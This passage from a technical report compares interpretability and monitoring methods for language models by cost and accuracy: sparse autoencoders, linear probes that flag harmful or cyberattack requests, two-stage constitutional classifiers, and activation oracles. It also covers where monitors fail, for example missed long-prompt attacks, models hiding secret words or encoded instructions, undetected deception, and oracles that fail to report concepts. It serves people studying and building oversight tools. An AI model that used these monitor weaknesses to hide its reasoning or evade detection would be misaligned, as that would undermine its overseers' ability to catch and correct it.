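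| A single neuron | 1 | 436,000 | \$870,000 |

If six of the 300 sampled neurons have the property, the best estimate is that 2 per cent of all the neurons have it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 4.3 per cent. That is between 3,000 and 20,000 neurons, which is precise enough to show that more than a few have the property.

A small random sample can therefore show that relevant neurons are uncommon, but ruling out even one with 95 per cent confidence means checking 95 per cent of all the neurons. A language model could label all 459,000 for about \$275 at the price assumed earlier, but the accuracy of its labels would then be the limit. If they miss one relevant neuron in five, even labelling every neuron cannot rule out a single relevant one with 95 per cent confidence. Checking neurons one by one also misses any mechanism that exists only in a combination of neurons.

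### Is full coverage necessary?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, distinguishes an ambitious approach that aims for complete understanding from a pragmatic one that works on specific safety tasks. The two approaches require different coverage of a network's layers and neurons.

The argument for analysing every layer and neuron is that a partial analysis could miss a hidden mechanism. A model might behave well until a rare phrase appears in the prompt, and the neurons that respond to the phrase could be in any layer. Barez and colleagues warn that deceptive behaviour may go undetected and that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Templeton and colleagues hope to investigate whether, for example, a model will never help to make weapons while certain features are inactive. That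 claim would be false if a mechanism in an unexamined layer could produce such help without those features.

The researchers also argue that a dictionary can reveal features nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't. In one test, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote that it had forgotten a word, although it is unable to forget. The active features included one for internal conflict, which the researchers say they might not have thought to look for. Strengthening this feature made the model output the word.

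The pragmatic side can reply that a team can judge a tool by whether it solves a problem. If disabling a feature stops a fault on thousands of new prompts, the team doesn't need to know what the other layers do. Google DeepMind moved in this direction in March 2025, when its interpretability team reported in a progress update that SAEs had done worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and that the team would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues, from the same company, add that comprehensive sets of dictionaries still require more resources than probes. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 in the hope that others would find it useful, so it shifted its research effort without rejecting SAEs.

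Dictionaries may still help to find unknown mechanisms despite poor results on one detection task, because the team in that case already knew what it was looking for. But even a dictionary for every layer doesn't cover the whole model, which is a problem for supporters of full coverage. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet they found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B accounted for 99.96 per cent of the variation in activations, but missed 33 per cent of the variation outside the one dominant direction.

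Whether partial analysis is enough depends on the claim. The bank needed only 200 neurons to show that nationality affects its decisions, and examining more of the model would not overturn that finding. To claim that nationality has no effect through any route, the bank would need to account for the whole computation, which no current set of dictionaries does. It can get better evidence for that claim by changing the nationality in thousands of applications and counting the decisions that change. Testing 10,000 applications this way requires 20,000 forward passes, which take 27 minutes and cost 89 cents. The result holds only for applications like the ones tested.

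## Reading a model's internals while it runs

Besides testing sample applications in advance, the bank can check each live application by reading the activations the model computes while processing the prompt. The simplest readings add almost nothing to the computation needed to run the model, but some more than double it. All of them require access to the activations, which the bank has if it runs the model itself but usually not if it rents one from a provider.

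The table shows how much computation several ways of reading the example model's internals add when it processes a 1,000-token prompt. The model alone uses 16 billion FLOPs per token. The last column gives the added daily cost for the 10 million prompts a day used earlier, at \$2 per GPU-hour. Running the model alone costs about \$440 a day.

| Reading | Added FLOPs per token | Share of the model's compute | Added time per prompt | Added cost per day |
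|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 8,192 | 0.00005% | under 1 ms | under \$6 |
| Linear probe on all 32 layers | 262,144 | 0.002% | under 1 ms | under \$6 |
| SAE encoder on one layer, 131,072 features | 1.07 billion | 6.7% | 5.4 ms | \$30 |
| Second language model, 50-token answer | 17 billion | 107% | 0.33 seconds | \$480 to \$1,800 |
| SAE encoders on all 32 layers | 34 billion | 215% | 0.17 seconds | \$950 |

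### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation $x$ by a learned weight, adds up the products, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b).$$

For each token, a probe that reads 4,096 numbers does 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, which is one two-millionth of the model's own computation. A probe that reads all $L$ layers of width $d$ takes $2Ld$ FLOPs.

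In practice, the software takes far longer to collect the activations and start the calculation than to do the arithmetic. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) timed a probe that predicts whether a model needs an external tool. On Llama 3.1 8B, reading every layer at the last token of the prompt added 0.35 milliseconds, although the arithmetic should take about a billionth of a second. That delay is 0.4 per cent of the time the model takes to process our 1,000-token prompt. Repeating the reading separately after every generated token would add about 7 per cent, since the model takes only 5 milliseconds to generate each one.

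*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) measured only the time taken to capture one layer's activations in a 7-billion-parameter model. This added no detectable delay for a single prompt and 0.067 per cent for a batch of eight. Probes also save memory. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model needed 6.5 to 7 gigabytes with a probe attached and 8 to 22.8 gigabytes with a separate classifier.

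Most of the one-time cost is for labelled examples. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used 3,175 examples to train probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes used one layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. Running that many 1,000-token prompts through the example model takes four minutes and costs 14 cents. But 1,928 of the examples were attack prompts that security experts had selected and labelled. At two minutes each and \$60 an hour, those labels would cost about \$3,900.

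Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of prompt that differed from the training examples. Some of these prompts were up to a million tokens of code, with or without a harmful request hidden inside. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate classifier that reads the text. The overall error in the last column weights a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

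| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Probe with learned token weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Highest single tokens, 20 scores added | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
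| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because harmless text outweighs a short harmful passage. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score +4 each, all others score −1, and the alarm goes off above zero. The average is +0.67 in a prompt of 60 tokens but −0.9 in one of 1,000. Taking the highest single score avoids this problem but can cause false alarms, because a few of a million harmless tokens will score high by chance. Using ten-token windows is a compromise between the two. Training on long prompts also solved the first problem, but took 22 times as much computation.

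A plain linear probe may be able to score higher than it did here. On 12 public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.81, while an ordinary logistic regression from earlier research reached 0.94. They attribute the gap to training settings that they had tuned for larger probes.

The ten-token version of the probe had an error nearly as low as Gemini 2.5 Flash's and used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the rest, fewer than a tenth of prompts, to Flash, the two together had a lower error than either alone, though the margins of error overlap. These figures come from offline tests. The findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini.

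### What probes cost in a deployed system

Anthropic has published figures for real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier. If the probe takes $c_1$ per token, the classifier takes $c_2$, and the probe passes on a share $f$ of the traffic, the total is

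$$c_1 + f\,c_2.$$

In a month-long trial on production traffic from December 2025, $f$ was 5.5 per cent, and the two stages together flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. Even if the second classifier were as large as the example model, the system would add 5.5 per cent to the computation, nearly all of it in the second stage. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the whole system would have an overhead of about 1 per cent on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7 per cent for its predecessor, which had no probes.

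Before the trial, the researchers tested an all-layer probe on about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to obtain harmful information. With the threshold set to flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probe missed roughly 1.4 per cent of the attacks. It did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and better than probes that read fewer layers. An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, was less favourable to probes. They trained single-layer probes on 70,000 synthetic prompts, and the better ones only matched a classifier that used about 2 per cent as much computation as the model. Their averaging probe did worse than the smallest classifier they tested.

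Handling false alarms can take more resources than running the probe. At 10 million prompts a day, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate produces 100,000 false alarms. If 1,000 prompts contain what the probe is meant to detect and it detects 900 of them, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. Rare events therefore usually require a second stage of checking, even when the probe is accurate.

### SAE encoders on live text

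An SAE scores every feature in its dictionary, instead of giving one score as a probe does. Only the encoder has to run during live use, and it takes as much computation per feature as a linear probe. With 131,072 features, the encoder takes $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 131{,}072 \approx 1.07$ billion FLOPs per token. Its weights take up another 1.07 gigabytes of memory, and reading them adds about 0.3 milliseconds to every generated token. A dictionary with 34 million features would take 275 billion FLOPs per token, 17 times as many as the model itself uses.

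Once a team knows which features it needs, it can compute only those. Computing 100 features takes 0.8 million FLOPs per token, or 0.005 per cent of the model's own computation. This doesn't work with designs that keep only the strongest few features, because the program has to compute every feature to find the strongest.

A middle-layer dictionary of this size costs about \$160 to train, or nothing if the team downloads one. Labels are an additional one-time cost in either case. The team doesn't have to choose its question in advance, but it does have to sort the output before anyone can use it. In the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained, up to 300 features were active on an average token, so a 1,000-token prompt could produce 300,000 readings. The active features together accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, so the readings could miss up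 to 35 per cent of it.

SAE features can also serve as the input to a probe, but the evidence on whether this improves accuracy is mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared such probes with ordinary ones under four difficult conditions: few examples, unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. The SAE probes did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objects to drawing broad conclusions from such tests, arguing that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that work much better on new kinds of data. His argument supports using dictionaries to understand a model, but it is not a reason to run an encoder when a team needs only one classifier.

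A commercial deployment had better results. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, built SAE probes that detect personal data for the Japanese company Rakuten. The probes did better than the alternatives when trained on synthetic text and tested on real text. They read the activations of a separate model and scored 96 per cent, compared with 51 per cent when the same model judged the text directly. Goodfire reports savings of 10 to 500 times over language-model judges of similar accuracy. These are the vendor's own figures for one task.

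### Asking a second model about the activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations, so asking a new question doesn't require training a new probe. Researchers introduced the approach in 2024 as LatentQA, for narrow topics such as a model's instructions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for general use.

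The oracle is a copy of the model with a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. For the example model, a typical adapter has about 42 million parameters and takes up 84 megabytes, so the model and its oracle can share the same 16 gigabytes of weights. The oracle's prompt contains a question and one placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the activation $v$ to the placeholder's own activation $h$, rescaled to the same length:

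$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answers questions about the instructions a model received. In the second, it answers yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, it predicts the words just before or after the ones whose activations it receives, and any text can supply such examples. Training took 10 hours on an H100 for an 8-billion-parameter model, or \$20 at our price. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a newer recipe in which the oracle receives activations from every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model. Training on its 22.6 million tokens would take about 5 hours at our assumed speed, plus the time to produce the activations.

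An oracle therefore takes little compute to train, and most of its compute goes into answering questions. If it reads an activation for every token of a 1,000-token prompt, it does about as much computation as the model did. A 50-token answer then takes at least another quarter of a second. Generating answers for many users together lowers the daily cost in the table from \$1,800 towards \$480. A yes/no question about a single activation takes only about 5 milliseconds, because the program processes about 30 tokens once and compares the probabilities of the two answers.

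The hardest test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle received activations from prompts that did not contain the word and had to name it. It was right 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another test, models followed encoded instructions that they would not reveal, and the oracle identified the instructions in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent. Oracles can therefore recover information that appears nowhere in the text, but the oracle's answers in the secret-word test were usually wrong.

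Free-text answers can also be too vague to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of published oracles on safety questions in which about half the answers were too generic to be right or wrong. It also reports that an oracle's written statement of confidence barely predicts whether its answer is correct.

### Looking up features and graphs online

Neuronpedia is a website that hosts SAE features and lets people explore them without a GPU. Users can search more than 50 million features and other directions in two ways. They can compare a search phrase with stored labels, without running the model being studied, or they can enter a text, which the site runs through the model to find the most active features.

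The site also computes attribution graphs on request, using software that Anthropic (2025) released publicly. Lin (2025) writes in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that a user gets a graph a few seconds after submitting a prompt. This seems to be the only waiting time Neuronpedia has published, and it applies to Gemma 2 2B, a model a quarter the size of the example model. Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by June 2025. In August, the site added graphs for a model with 4 billion parameters.

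A few seconds is fast enough for a dialogue, but this speed is possible only because other people have already trained the transcoders and labelled the features. Neuronpedia had labelled the features in layers 16 to 25 with a new method that also considers which words a feature makes more likely. One feature that predicts the digit 8 had been labelled "citation numbers", and the new method labelled it "say 8". Lin warns that automatic labels still often fail, so a wrong label can make a correct graph misleading.

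*Circuit Tracing* explains that the method replaces the model's MLP blocks with transcoders that only approximate them, so the graph describes a substitute for the model. Neuronpedia therefore presents the graphs as hypotheses, which researchers can check by changing activations in the original model. A bank that has fine-tuned its own model has another problem, because the stored examples and labels describe the published version.

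### How to catch a wrong reading

A probe is trained to detect only what its labels mark. One that detects forged payslips will not necessarily detect forged identity papers, and it may have learned to recognise a particular document template instead of forgery. The team should test it on sources, lengths and languages absent from the training data. The team can also insert known cases into live traffic. If the probe catches all of 300 such cases, its miss rate for cases of that kind is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

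The alarm threshold needs its own test. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* used 100 harmless examples to set a threshold that should have kept false alarms below 10 per cent, but the rate in the test was 18.7 per cent. Such limits hold only if live traffic resembles the examples used to set the threshold. Ordinary differences between servers, such as batch size or numerical precision, seem to matter less. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained 768 probes and found that the ones that read prompts still worked after a change in either.

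A simpler signal may work as well as a probe. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared probes for false statements with the probability the model assigned to its own output. In models with more than 410 million parameters, this probability detected errors about as well as the probes or better, and it needs no training. A probe can still be useful when the warning has to come before the first word of the answer.

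To check whether a dictionary lacks a concept, the team can write 100 texts that contain it and 100 similar ones that don't. It uses half of the texts to look for a feature that distinguishes the two groups, and the other half to test that feature. It also trains a plain probe on the same activations. If the probe can distinguish the groups but no single feature can, the model represents the concept but the dictionary has no separate feature for it. The 200 runs take 16 seconds. This method only covers concepts that someone thinks of testing. For the others, a service can measure how badly the SAE reconstructs each live activation, which adds only about 2.5 million FLOPs per token when 300 features are active. A large error suggests that the dictionary is missing something, but the dictionary may be incomplete even when the error is small.

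An oracle's invented answers are harder to spot because they read as well as true ones. A useful check is to repeat the question with activations from an unrelated prompt. If the answer stays the same, the oracle is probably guessing from the question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model is treating a prompt as a test or as real use. It presents the two options in both orders because an oracle may favour whichever comes last. The team should also try at least 100 questions with known answers. On 100 yes/no questions, random guessing gets 60 or more right only about 3 per cent of the time.

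Another safeguard is to generate several answers and keep only what most of them agree on. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* reports that this reduces invented answers, and generating ten answers in one batch takes little longer than generating one. But an oracle can make the same mistake in all ten. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles that fail to report particular concepts even when the activations contain them. When an oracle reports no sign of a problem, the team should therefore check with a probe trained for that problem before relying on the answer.
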